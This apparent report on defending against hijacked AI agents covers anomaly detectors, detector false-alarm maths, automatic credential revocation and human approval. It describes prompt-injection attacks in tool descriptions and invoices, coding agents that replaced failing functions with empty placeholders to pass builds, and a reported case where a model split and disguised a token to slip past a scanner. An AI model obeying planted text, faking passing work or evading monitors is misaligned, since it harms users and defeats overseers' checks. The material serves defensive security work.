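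A detector like this should handle the Bun burst well, because each file went through the same short procedure of translation, two reviews and corrections, and the rules describe a procedure regardless of how often it runs. Both agents in the tests also followed fixed workflows, and their normal traces averaged about 5 calls for the clinic agent and 9 for the purchasing agent. The detector would work less well for a general office assistant, whose tasks differ every day, because it would flag many of the new sequences the assistant produced.

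### Finding the text behind a call

A hijack may not be visible in a trace when the planted text is in a tool's description. This text can affect what the agent does even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, and the trace then shows only legitimate tools. Wang and colleagues, who built MindGuard to detect such attacks, give the example of a description with an instruction to read the user's login keys before creating a folder.

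MindGuard instead examines a language model's attention, the internal numerical weight it gives each piece of earlier text when writing a word. Wang and colleagues found that text that influenced a tool call usually received much more attention than text that didn't.

MindGuard first divides what the model has read into the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. It removes pieces of text that attract attention whatever the model is doing, then squares the remaining weights and adds them up, which gives a few strong links more influence than many weak ones. Finally, it calculates this ratio for every tool the agent didn't call:

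$$\text{anomaly ratio} = \frac{\text{influence of the uncalled tool's description}}{\text{influence of the user's request} + \text{influence of the called tool's description}}$$

It does this separately for the choice of tool and for the arguments. In the payroll example, suppose a calendar tool's description has an influence of 0.6 on the recipient's address, the clerk's request has 0.2 and the mail tool's description has 0.3. The ratio of the calendar tool's influence to the other two combined is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. If the alarm threshold is 0.9, MindGuard flags the email and names the calendar tool as the source. In a legitimate email, the calendar tool's influence might be 0.05 and the other two might add up to 0.9, for a ratio of about 0.06.

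Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on five open models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. Overall accuracy ranged from 89.0 to 98.8 per cent, depending on the model and its settings. The table shows how the threshold affected the results for one model, Qwen3-8B. It separates calls made with no poisoned text present from harmless calls made when the model could see poisoned text but ignored it.

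| Alarm threshold | Recall | False positives, poisoned text ignored | False positives, no poisoned text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard could usually tell an agent that obeyed a planted line from one that ignored it. But the recall figures come from only 68 successful attacks, so a recall of 91.2 per cent means it detected 62. When MindGuard detected an attack, it identified the right tool in 95.5 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. That would help a responder who has to remove the planted text before restarting the agent. The check takes less than a second and needs no second model.

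MindGuard requires access to the model's attention weights, so a customer who reaches a closed model over the internet can't use it. Wang and colleagues therefore expect model providers, and organizations that run open models themselves, to install it.

The ratio also covers only tool descriptions. An instruction hidden in an invoice reaches the model in the result of an earlier tool call, and a legitimate payment may depend heavily on the same result, which contains the amount to pay. Extending MindGuard to attacks in tool results would therefore probably cause more false alarms.

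Attackers who know about MindGuard could try to write text that changes a decision without drawing much of the model's attention. Wang and colleagues think this would be hard, since the text has to influence the model somehow, but they offer no proof and acknowledge that attention isn't strictly a cause of the output.

### Comparing actions with the request

Both detectors so far leave out the simplest question a supervisor would ask, which is whether the user wanted this. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which presents an open-source set of safety tools for agents, includes an experimental check for this called AlignmentCheck. It gives a second language model the user's stated objective and the agent's whole trace, and the second model flags actions that depart from the objective. It needs neither a history of normal traces nor access to the agent's attention weights. (The next section gives its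 error rates.)

AlignmentCheck reads the whole trace because a single step can look fine by itself. Opening the payroll folder is reasonable if the clerk asked for the payroll file, but suspicious if the clerk asked about opening hours. In the redirected email example, the second model could detect that the clerk said "the auditor" but the agent wrote to someone else. It might still miss this if the clerk gave no address and the attacker's address contained the auditor's name.

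A user's request can explain a burst of thousands of calls. "Translate these 1,448 files" explains a huge number of commits, but not an email to an outsider. It is harder to judge whether a call fits a vague request such as "sort out the supplier problem", because almost any message to a supplier could be part of the job.

A model that checks an agent's actions against the literal wording of its instructions can also miss bad work. Sumner asked his agents to get all the parts of Bun to compile, and some did it by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. A model that compared those edits with his request might have found nothing wrong. Sumner was already using other copies of Claude as reviewers, which saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. He stopped the placeholders by also telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph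 to justify it.

The second model has a weakness that counters and learned rules don't, because it reads a trace that may contain the attacker's text. An attacker could plant a line claiming that the user approved the new address, or one addressed to the second model itself. Giving the second model only the request and the agent's calls, without the web pages and emails that the agent read, would reduce this risk. But it would make legitimate actions, such as a payment to an account number that appears only in the invoice, harder to understand.

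### What Microsoft Entra measures

Many companies will get their first anomaly alarms for agents from the system that manages their logins. Microsoft's version, Entra ID Protection, learns a baseline for each agent and marks the agent as risky if its behaviour departs from it. Microsoft lists six detections:

- **Unfamiliar resource access:** the agent tries to reach something it doesn't usually use.
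- **Sign-in spike:** the agent signs in more often than usual.
- **Failed access attempt:** the agent tries to reach something it has no permission for.
- **Sign-in by a risky user:** the agent acts for a user whose own account may be in an attacker's hands.
- **Confirmed compromised:** an administrator has decided that an attacker controls the agent.
- **Threat intelligence:** the activity matches an attack pattern that Microsoft knows.

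The fifth records a person's decision. The others mostly concern sign-ins and access to resources, and none measures what the agent does with its tools after it signs in. An agent could sign in once, receive a token and make 4,000 tool calls without causing a sign-in spike. The redirected payroll email would probably not raise an alarm either, because the accounts agent uses the mail service every day. Entra could help more with a hijacked agent that searches systems it has never used.

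All six detections are "offline", which in Entra means the system calculates them after the sign-in. A company can set a policy that automatically blocks agents with a high risk level, but the block may come after the damage is done. Detection time could be the largest term in the earlier formula.

Agents are themselves automated, so a company that starts 64 of them under one identity for an urgent job could cause the same spike in sign-ins that Microsoft says can mean an attacker is using automation or a toolkit. Microsoft says elsewhere that policies based on such signals don't affect legitimate agents. But Entra has a button for marking false positives, and Microsoft's description of the detections doesn't include a false positive rate.

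Clicking "confirm safe" tells Entra to avoid flagging similar activity in future, while "dismiss risk" closes the alarm but keeps the detection active. After a one-time burst, an administrator should normally choose "dismiss risk", because after "confirm safe" Entra may miss the next spike, which could be an attack.

The list contains no detection for sign-ins from an unfamiliar place or device. Microsoft explains that agents get tokens without the device, location and multi-factor login signals that help Entra decide whether to trust a person. For agents on AWS, the GuardDuty service detects calls from unexpected regions and known malicious addresses. These checks matter most when someone has stolen the agent's key.

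### When someone else has the key

When a thief uses a copied key, the agent's own behaviour gives no sign of it. TraceAegis would miss the thief's calls unless they passed through its gateway, and neither MindGuard nor AlignmentCheck would have anything to examine.

Unit 42, the research and incident response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has investigated a series of such thefts. The attackers stole keys for AI models to supply a grey market in cheap access. Resellers called transfer stations attach a stolen key to a customer's request and forward it to the model's provider. Attackers collect the keys from file shares and code repositories, or with malicious software packages that developers install. In some cases, a transfer station was using an exposed key within minutes, and the victim owed nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped it.

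These keys were for calling a model rather than a mail service or a bank, but they show how the signals differ. Unit 42 says transfer stations can generate tens of millions of calls a day. Ten million a day is about 116 a second, far more than most agents would make, though a station may spread its calls over many keys. Sumner's agents also ran up a large bill, but on a server he had chosen and for a task he was watching.

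The source of the calls is therefore the best clue. Unit 42 published 12 network addresses that malicious calls came from, along with the label the callers' software used to identify itself. A company can search its logs for these, but both go out of date quickly, and attackers can rent new addresses. The label will also match harmless software, because it is close to the default for any program written in Go.

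Comparing the host's trace with the service's log stays useful longer than a list of addresses. If the trace contains 1,200 calls for a given hour and the service's log contains 5,200 with the same key, some other program made 4,000 of them. A hijacked or confused agent wouldn't cause this difference, and neither would a legitimate burst, because the host records every call the agent makes. The usual harmless cause is a second program that shares the key, and giving each agent its own key prevents this.

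The comparison fails if the thief can alter the logs. Unit 42 describes attackers who took over developers' accounts and used them to create new keys, remove spending limits and switch off logging and usage alerts. A company should therefore restrict who can change these settings and alert a second person whenever one of them is changed.

Unit 42 also recommends limiting keys to the company's own network where the service allows it, so that a copied key won't work from a transfer station. This limit wouldn't stop a hijacked agent, which uses its own key on the right machine, or a thief who has broken into that machine.

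## False alarms and the threshold for automatic revocation

Harmless events can produce every signal in the previous section, so any detector that uses those signals will raise some false alarms. The share of its alarms that are correct depends on the detector's accuracy and on how rare hijacks are. If hijacks are rare, a detector can classify nearly every session correctly even though most of the sessions it flags are harmless.

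### From error rates to precision

Let *h* be the hijack rate (the share of sessions that attackers hijack), *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate. The detector correctly flags a share *hR* of all sessions and wrongly flags a share (1 − *h*)*F*. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{hR}{hR + (1-h)F}$$

One of the detectors that Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* had a recall of 0.682 and a false positive rate of 0.045. If 2 per cent of sessions are hijacked, then in every 1,000 sessions the detector flags about 14 of the 20 hijacked ones and about 44 of the 980 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore only 24 per cent (14 of 58 alarms), although it classifies 95 per cent of all sessions correctly.

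The same calculation is quicker with odds:

$$\text{odds that an alarm is correct} = \frac{h}{1-h} \times \frac{R}{F}$$

Here the ratio of correct to false alarms is 1/49 × 15.2 = 0.31, or about three correct alarms for every ten false ones. At this hijack rate, most alarms would be correct only if the recall were more than 49 times the false positive rate.

The 2 per cent figure is an assumption, and it may be too high. At that rate, a company running 1,000 agent sessions a day would suffer 20 successful hijacks a day. If one session in 1,000 were hijacked, the same detector would raise about 66 false alarms for each correct one. Abbasi and colleagues say only that the real share is probably small and that security teams don't know it.

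Published results look much weaker after this correction. TraceAegis had a precision of 97 per cent on the clinic agent, but half of its test traces were abnormal. If only 2 per cent had been abnormal, its precision would have been about 37 per cent, with 19 correct alarms and 33 false ones per 1,000 traces. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, including the one of TraceAegis. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

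Error rates per call also need converting to rates per session. MindGuard wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent of harmless calls at one of its settings. If such errors are independent, a harmless session of 20 calls has a 7.7 per cent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.996²⁰). A rule that revoked access at the first flagged call would therefore stop about one such session in 13.

### What the detectors caught

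Abbasi and colleagues used two collections of traces. AgentDrift contains 12,536 sessions, written by a language model, about email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. Of these, 5,536 are hijacked, 4,000 are ordinary harmless sessions, 1,500 are harmless but hard to tell from attacks, and 1,500 contain failed attacks. AgentDojo contains recorded runs of five commercial models on office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. From these, Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 runs in which the attacker succeeded and 392 without an attack.

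The experimenters trained several simple detectors on AgentDrift. Two were logistic regressions, which add up weighted features of a session. One used only behavioural features, such as the number of calls and the length of the results, and the other also included how often the agent used each tool. A third detector was a small neural network that took the tool names in order as input. The experimenters set each detector's threshold at the score that would catch 80 per cent of the hijacked sessions in the training data, and didn't adjust it for the test.

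They also tested AlignmentCheck, which uses a second language model to compare an agent's actions with the user's request. They ran it once with the open model Llama 3.3 70B and once with the commercial model Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table gives the results for 1,000 sessions at a 2 per cent hijack rate.

| Detector | Test data | Recall | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
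| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour only | AgentDrift | 79.5% | 28.4% | 16 | 278 | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 15 | 188 | 7.6% |
| Sequence of tools | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 14 | 44 | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 17 | 217 | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 17 | 307 | 5.4% |
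| AlignmentCheck with Llama | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 18 | 170 | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 18 | 37 | 32.0% |

The logistic regression with tool counts raised about 12 false alarms for every correct one. Its AUROC, a common measure of detector quality, was still 0.88, compared with 0.5 for a detector that guesses. This means that, given one hijacked and one harmless session, it would score the hijacked one higher 88 per cent of the time. AUROC doesn't change with the hijack rate, so a vendor could advertise a score of 0.88 for a detector even though 92 per cent of its alarms are false.

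Precision also depends on the kind of harmless sessions the detector sees. The same logistic regression flagged 12 per cent of the ordinary harmless sessions and 39 per cent of the hard ones. At a 2 per cent hijack rate, its precision would be 11.7 per cent if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9 per cent if all were hard. A company whose agents often do unusual work is likely to see precision nearer the lower figure.

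One detector looked almost perfect. It only weighted words and word pairs, yet it caught 76 per cent of the hijacked AgentDrift sessions and flagged none of the 825 harmless ones. The language model that wrote AgentDrift had used different wording for each type of session, and the detector had learned the wording. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74 per cent of the ordinary harmless training sessions but in only 5 per cent of the hijacked ones. (Even if the result were genuine, 825 sessions without a false alarm would guarantee a precision of only 77 per cent at this hijack rate.)

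### New tools and new data

The trained detectors got much worse when agents used tools that hadn't appeared in the training data. Abbasi and colleagues measured this by hiding a growing share of the tool names from the detectors during the test and changing nothing else in the sessions. With every name hidden, the sequence detector's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.67, while the detector that used only behaviour stayed at 0.83. The more elaborate detectors had lost their advantage by the time about half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar names.

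The effect on false alarms is worse for automatic revocation. The sequence detector's false positive rate rose from 4.5 to 73.7 per cent. If a company replaced all its agents' tools, a rule based on this detector could revoke access for almost three-quarters of its harmless sessions.

The experimenters found that hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training was an easy way to teach the detector to work without them. Its false positive rate then stayed between 5 and 7 per cent however many names they hid in the test. It still ranked sessions less well when the tools were new, so after a major change of tools a company should let the detector raise alarms but not revoke credentials until someone has rechecked its error rate.

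The detectors transferred even less well to a different collection of traces, and none of those trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The logistic regression with tool counts flagged 22.4 per cent of the attack-free runs and 22.5 per cent of the hijacked ones. The same types of detector reached AUROCs of 0.74 to nearly 1 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so the task was learnable. The two collections differ in their tools, their attacks and what counts as a hijack, and the results don't show which difference caused the failure.

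AlignmentCheck did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo for both language models, perhaps because it needs no training on an agent's past sessions. That result may be somewhat inflated, since Meta, which released AlignmentCheck, had evaluated it on AgentDojo. Its precision with the open model was still below 10 per cent. With Claude, precision was 32 per cent on AgentDojo, but that figure depends on about 15 false alarms in 392 runs, and its 95 per cent interval is 20 to 59 per cent. On AgentDrift, precision with Claude was only 5.4 per cent.

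A company can't take a detector's precision from a benchmark or a brochure. It can estimate the false positive rate by running the detector on its own sessions for a few weeks without letting it revoke credentials. Nearly all the sessions will be harmless, so the share that the detector flags will be close to its false positive rate. Recall is harder to measure because it requires real or staged attacks.

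### A detected hijack may already be over

The study's recall figures don't show how much harm the detectors would have prevented, because each detector scored sessions only after they had finished. If a hijacked agent sends the payroll file to an attacker and the detector flags the session a minute later, the session counts towards recall, but the attacker still has the file. A detector that has to decide before each call sees less of the trace, so its recall could be much lower.

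The attackers in the study also didn't adapt to the detectors. Signals that an attacker can influence are weaker evidence than the results suggest.

### The break-even point

Low precision doesn't rule out automatic revocation, because a missed hijack can cost much more than a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged session is hijacked. *C* is the cost of stopping a harmless session, and *L* is the loss that a stop would still avert if the session is hijacked. Revoking access costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and leaving it in place costs *pL*. Revocation is therefore the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which gives

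$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose a wrong stop costs $200 in delay and staff time. If a stop would avert a loss of $20,000, the threshold is 200/20,200, or about 1 per cent. If it would avert only $1,000, the threshold is 200/1,200, or about 17 per cent.

Both figures can come from one attack. Suppose a fraudster gets the accounts agent to make 21 payments of $1,000 each. Revoking the credential after the first payment prevents $20,000 in losses, while revoking it after the twentieth prevents $1,000. After the last payment, *L* is zero for that session, and revocation makes sense only if the attacker could use the credential again. A slow detector therefore needs much higher precision than a fast one.

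Every detector in the table exceeds the 1 per cent threshold, even the one with 307 false alarms. Only the results for the sequence detector (24 per cent) and AlignmentCheck with Claude on AgentDojo (32 per cent) exceed 17 per cent.

Which detector is better also depends on the size of the loss, *L*. If each correct alarm averts the full loss and *L* is $1,000, the sequence detector would save about $4,800 per 1,000 sessions after the cost of its false alarms, while the logistic regression with tool counts would lose about $22,000. If *L* is $20,000, both would save more than $260,000, and the logistic regression would save slightly more because it catches one or two more hijacks.

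These results assume a 2 per cent hijack rate. With $20,000 at stake, revoking on the sequence detector's alarms pays off if attackers hijack at least one session in about 1,500. With $1,000 at stake, it pays off only if they hijack at least one in 77. A company that has never confirmed a hijack can't easily tell whether its own rate is high enough.

The cost of a wrong stop includes everything the revocation cuts off. If twenty agents share a key and each stoppage costs $200, *C* is $4,000. One threshold then rises from 1 to 17 per cent and the other from 17 to 80 per cent. None of the detectors in the table reaches 80 per cent.

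The rule also applies to each alarm separately, while precision is an average over strong and weak alarms. If the detector gives scores, a company can revoke credentials when the score is high enough and respond more mildly to other alarms, but it first has to turn the scores into probabilities. For instance, before choosing the security score at which Trust3 AI's switch acts automatically, a buyer would need to know how often agents with that score turn out to be hijacked.

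### The case for revoking automatically

The argument for letting a rule revoke access without waiting for a person has five premises:

1. A hijacked agent can do serious damage before a person responds.
2. Revocation takes effect soon enough to prevent much of that damage.
3. The alarms are correct often enough to pass the break-even point.
4. A wrong stop is cheap, and somebody can quickly undo it.
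5. The control stays switched on, and attackers can't exploit it.

The premise about speed is the easiest to accept. In the earlier example, taking 30 minutes to decide allowed 7,200 more calls. The Finnish technology outlet ETN reports that even Check Point, a security company that argues against frequent use of kill switches, says the response to a hijack has to be immediate and automatic because people can't react at machine speed.

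How the bank checks tokens determines whether revocation takes effect soon enough. According to the break-even figures, the premise about correct alarms holds for large losses but not for many small ones.

The usual objection to the fourth premise is that stopping an agent can lose work. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* warns that fast containment can disrupt legitimate agents. ETN's examples of work left unfinished are a software migration, a customer request and a report. Vendors reply that they can limit the damage. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) reports the company's claim that its kill switch affects a single agent and can be reversed. This would keep *C* from growing with the number of agents. As with MuleSoft's quarantine, though, a wrongly stopped agent still loses working time until somebody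 reverses the stop.

A low false positive rate keeps the loss of completed safe tasks small. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested safety controls for agents that carry out physical tasks. Without any control, the agent completed 64.8 per cent of its safe tasks. With a control called AgentSpec, which had a false positive rate of 3.4 per cent, it completed 63.8 per cent. Across the controls tested, the completion rate generally fell as the false positive rate rose.

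Users may also switch the control off or work around it, as Check Point warns. ETN's report of that warning gives no figure for how often this happens, but the detectors' error rates make it plausible. A clerk who runs 20 harmless sessions a day would have about one wrongly stopped by the sequence detector, and about four by the logistic regression with tool counts, which is more than most people would tolerate.

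An administrator can stop the clerk from turning off the detector, but the clerk can then use an agent that the company doesn't know about and that has no detector. Revoking automatically only where *L* is large is the more durable solution. If an alarm automatically revokes the accounts agent's payment token but not its token for reading mail, most false alarms won't interrupt the clerk's work.

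### Stops that an attacker wants

Attackers can also set off the alarm on purpose, for instance by planting instructions that cause the loops and permission refusals described earlier. Suppose an attacker sends the accounts agent 50 invoices containing such instructions the day before the company has to pay its suppliers. If each invoice causes a stop that costs $200, the company loses $10,000 and pays its suppliers late.

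Precision doesn't measure this problem. When an agent obeys a planted instruction to loop, the alarm counts as correct because the agent has been hijacked, but stopping the agent is what the attacker wanted. AgentDojo includes attacks of this type, which aim only to keep the agent from finishing the user's task, so revoking its credentials in a live system would complete them. These attacks account for 101 of the 2,294 hijacked runs in the study by Abbasi and colleagues.

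A detector that judges what the agent does is harder to exploit than one that reacts to suspicious text. Abbasi and colleagues also looked at 4,987 AgentDojo runs in which the planted instruction failed. AlignmentCheck with Llama flagged 21 per cent of them, not much more than the 17 per cent of attack-free runs it flagged. With Claude, the figures were 6 and 4 per cent. The word-based detector, trained on AgentDojo for this comparison, flagged 31 per cent of the failed attacks. An attacker whose text the agent ignores would therefore cause few extra false alarms from AlignmentCheck, which doesn't read that text.

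A separate token for each session would also limit each stop to one invoice. The system should set that invoice aside, or a new session will read it and stop as well.

A cap on automatic revocations, such as five an hour, would prevent an attacker from shutting down everything. But an attacker could use up the cap with five decoys and then start the real attack. After the fifth revocation, the system should hold all payments for a person to check but still let agents read mail and look up orders. The attacker could then delay payments but not steal them.

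### Milder responses first

The break-even formula compares revocation with doing nothing, but a company usually has other options. It can block a single call, close one tool or pause the session. Suppose that blocking the payment tool costs $20 if the alarm is false and averts 80 per cent of the loss if it is correct. Revocation costs $200 and averts all of it. Revocation then has to justify its extra cost of $180 by averting the remaining 20 per cent:

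$$p > \frac{180}{180 + 0.2L}$$

| Loss at stake | Block payments above | Revoke instead of doing nothing above | Revoke instead of blocking payments above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| $1,000 | 2% | 17% | 47% |

At $1,000, the sequence detector's precision of 24 per cent justifies revocation only if there is no milder option. If the company can block payments, doing so and leaving the rest of the agent's access in place is better. At $20,000, revocation is worthwhile even if the company can block payments. These costs are invented, but a good alternative will always raise the threshold for revocation.

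Some tools for building agents already have such steps. Strands Agents, a software kit, lets a handler inspect each attempted tool call and then allow it, cancel it with feedback to the agent, or ask a person.

A system can also use a second detector to choose between a mild response and revocation. Suppose it blocks payments when the sequence detector raises an alarm, and revokes access only if AlignmentCheck with Llama also flags the session. If the detectors' errors were independent, precision for revocation would rise from 24 to 54 per cent on the AgentDrift figures, while recall would fall from 68 to 58 per cent. The real gain in precision would probably be smaller, because a harmless session that triggers one detector is likely to trigger the other.

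### Steering instead of stopping

Check Point proposes another mild response, which it calls agentic steering. Software checks each action the agent plans to take against the agent's original task. It allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to offer the agent a safe way to continue. ETN reports that in Check Point's own experiments, offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without any security controls.

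ETN gives no numbers for these experiments and doesn't name the models, the attacks or a paper, so its readers can't check the claim. It says only that Check Point ran them in a research setting, not as a test of a commercial product. Check Point also has an interest in the result because it sells the AI Defense Plane, which includes "runtime control" of agents, according to Help Net Security's *Check Point unveils AI Defense Plane*.

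Steering also blocks the dangerous call, so it isn't surprising that it prevents about as many attacks as blocking does. The two differ in what the agent does next. The comparison doesn't include revocation, and Check Point wants an immediate stop for agents that an attacker has taken over. It recommends steering mainly for agents that pursue their task too persistently and overstep, which it considers the more common problem.

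Other groups have also found benefits from giving agents feedback. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks where an agent's data comes from and where it goes. When an action breaks a rule, the system gives the agent feedback about that rule and the situation. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of attacks on agents, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed more of their tasks than they did with no defence. *ToolSafe* (2026) compared feedback with a defence that ends the run when it detects an injection. Ending the run made agents safer but noticeably reduced the number of harmless tasks they completed, while feedback improved both safety and completion. These teams were also testing their own systems, but neither result depends on Check Point's data.

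Steering still needs an accurate detector. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents against manipulative conversations, compared two guards that check tool calls before they run. The first blocked at least one call in 2.6 per cent of the harmless conversations, and the second, which used a checklist, did so in 24.7 per cent. Of all the conversations in which a guard blocked a call, 91.7 per cent still ended safely with the first guard, but only 64.6 per cent did with the second. Some of the second guard's blocks were reasonable, for instance when the agent had skipped a required confirmation. But in 101 harmless conversations it never approved a call that the agent was allowed to make, and the task failed in 100 of them.

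Stronger protection can also stop more harmless work. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) gave agents safety instructions for loading third-party add-ons. When the agents could choose whether to read the instructions, they wrongly held back on 1.9 per cent of the harmless add-ons. Requiring them to read the instructions first made them much safer but raised that rate to 22.5 per cent. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, prompts the agent to check any action that looks sensitive and lets the agent continue if the check shows the action is safe. It still wrongly stopped 5.1 per cent of harmless tasks.

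In *StepGuard* (2026), which also replaces blocked calls with feedback, about a quarter of the false alarms came from sessions in which the agent had encountered something suspicious and handled it safely. Others involved external actions that the user had authorized. Sending the payroll file to the auditor is one such action, so a steering system could keep turning the agent away from the task the clerk assigned.

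Steering does nothing about a stolen key, because the thief's program won't read the feedback. But if the agent is still running, the company can use its reaction to help decide whether to revoke. Suppose half of hijacked agents try the forbidden action again after a block, but only one harmless agent in twenty does. A second attempt then multiplies the odds of a hijack by ten. If the sequence detector raises an alarm, the probability of a hijack is 24 per cent. A second attempt would raise it to about 76 per cent, enough to justify revocation even with only $1,000 at stake. The system would have blocked both attempts, so the company wouldn't have lost a payment by waiting for the second.

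## Human approval for high-stakes actions

Software can hold a suspicious payment, but someone still has to decide whether it should go through. People answer slowly and get tired, so a company has to choose which decisions to give them and what happens if they don't answer.

### Which actions are high-stakes

A high-stakes action is costly and hard to undo. To apply this to a particular action, a company can ask whether it could reverse the action, how much it would lose if the action were wrong, whether the action reaches anyone outside the organization, and whether it changes anyone's permissions. All four questions help to estimate one quantity:

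**residual loss = damage − damage the company can reverse + cost of reversing it**

An action is high-stakes if its residual loss could exceed a limit the company sets in advance. It matters whether the action reaches outside the organization, because the company can't reverse that damage alone. It can restore its own database, but it can't undo the disclosure of the payroll file to an outsider. A change of permissions may do no damage at first, so the loss estimate has to include any damage the change makes possible later.

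Suppose refunds above €500 need human approval, and a support agent issues a €4 refund 5,000 times. No single refund comes near the limit, but together they cost €20,000. The limit should apply to the credential's running total across all sessions, which would hold the 126th refund for approval. The reviewer should then get one request for the remaining 4,875 refunds, showing the €19,500 total and the list of customers.

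Deleting 40,000 customer records may not be high-stakes if the company has an hour-old backup and can restore it in two hours. It would lose some staff time and an hour of new entries. This holds only if someone has tested the backup and the agent's credential can't delete it too. Software can check some of this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a check that looks for unsaved work before the company's coding agent runs a command that could discard it.

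In a harder case at an Australian gym, an AI assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). It couldn't undo the removal. The loss was probably no more than the value of one class, but the other customer had never agreed to that risk, so a company should set a much lower limit for losses to outsiders, perhaps zero.

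### Three decisions a person can make

A person can approve an action before it runs, decide whether a flagged agent may continue, or restore an agent's access after revocation.

| Decision | What the agent can do meanwhile | If nobody answers | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve a high-stakes action | Everything except that action | The action doesn't run | One person who knows the task |
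| Let a flagged agent continue | Nothing, if the system pauses it first | The agent stays paused | One person who can read the trace |
| Restore access after revocation | Nothing that needs the credential | The credential stays invalid | Two people |

If nobody answers a request for prior approval, the system should treat it as refused, because a late action usually does less harm than a wrong one. If a late payment costs €40 and a wrong one costs €1,840, holding the payment makes sense whenever the chance of an error is above about 2 per cent (40/1,880). If the chance is lower, the company didn't need to ask. This rule fails where inaction is dangerous, as with an agent that closes a valve when pressure rises, so the company should authorize such actions in advance.

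A flagged agent is harder to judge because the reviewer has to understand a whole trace. At the precision of the sequence detector described earlier, about three in four alarms would be false, so the right answer would usually be "continue". A reviewer who learns this may stop reading the traces. Pausing the agent before the review at least prevents a hijacked agent from acting while the reviewer decides.

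Restoring an agent's access carries the most risk because a wrong decision returns all of it at once. The planted text may still be in the mailbox, and the people waiting for the agent's work will want it running again quickly.

### How a sound approval works

Suppose the accounts agent tries to pay €1,840 to an account ending 77. A sound approval takes six steps:

1. The agent's host holds the payment call instead of sending it.
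2. The host writes the approval request from the call's exact arguments, including the payee, the full account number and the amount.
3. It sends the request to the clerk through a channel that the agent can't use.
4. The clerk approves or refuses. If the clerk hasn't answered by 17:00, the host treats this as a refusal.
5. Just before sending the payment, the host compares its arguments with the approved ones and cancels the approval if anything differs.
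6. The agent gets a token for this payment only, which expires after five minutes.

If the agent wrote the request itself, it could describe the payment as "the usual supplier invoice" and leave out the new account number.

The comparison in step 5 has to cover everything that determines what the action does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents harming files, describes as an example a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but whoever approves it authorizes any code the script contains. The host should therefore show what the script does. It should also include the script's contents in the comparison, because otherwise the agent could rewrite the file after the approval.

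Approvals should expire, because circumstances can change before the agent acts. If a clerk approves a payment to a supplier at 09:00 and the supplier reports at noon that someone has broken into its mailbox, the agent shouldn't be able to use the approval at 16:00. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from several governments, warns that attackers can exploit an old "allow" decision if a system checks permissions only at start-up. It recommends issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them.

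The separate channel is especially important for the accounts agent because that agent reads mail with the clerk's own token. If the approval request arrived as an email with an "approve" link, a hijacked agent could open the email and approve its own payment. A phone app with its own login would prevent this as long as the agent can't obtain that login.

The host also needs to enforce refusals. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, then saw the agent continue with a different approach and didn't know whether it was still staying within the boundary. After the clerk refuses the payment, the host should block that payee for the rest of the session, whichever tool the agent tries next.

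### Listing the dangerous actions

Human approval makes agents safer only if dangerous actions reach a reviewer who can judge them and actually checks them, and if the delay is tolerable. The system therefore needs rules for which actions require approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common approach, in which the system first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. A short list of allowed actions sends reviewers too many requests, but lengthening it lets more dangerous actions run without approval.

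Users may not be good at writing these lists. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a randomized study in which some participants wrote their own permission policy and others approved actions as they came up. Among 94 participants, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval (95 per cent interval: 10 to 40 points). Only 16 of the 94 wrote policies, but the result was similar with more policy writers.

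Even a good list of actions that require approval can miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner found an authentication token in the attempt and blocked it. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together when the program ran. A rule that requires approval for sending a token wouldn't have applied, because the complete token didn't appear in one place until the program ran.

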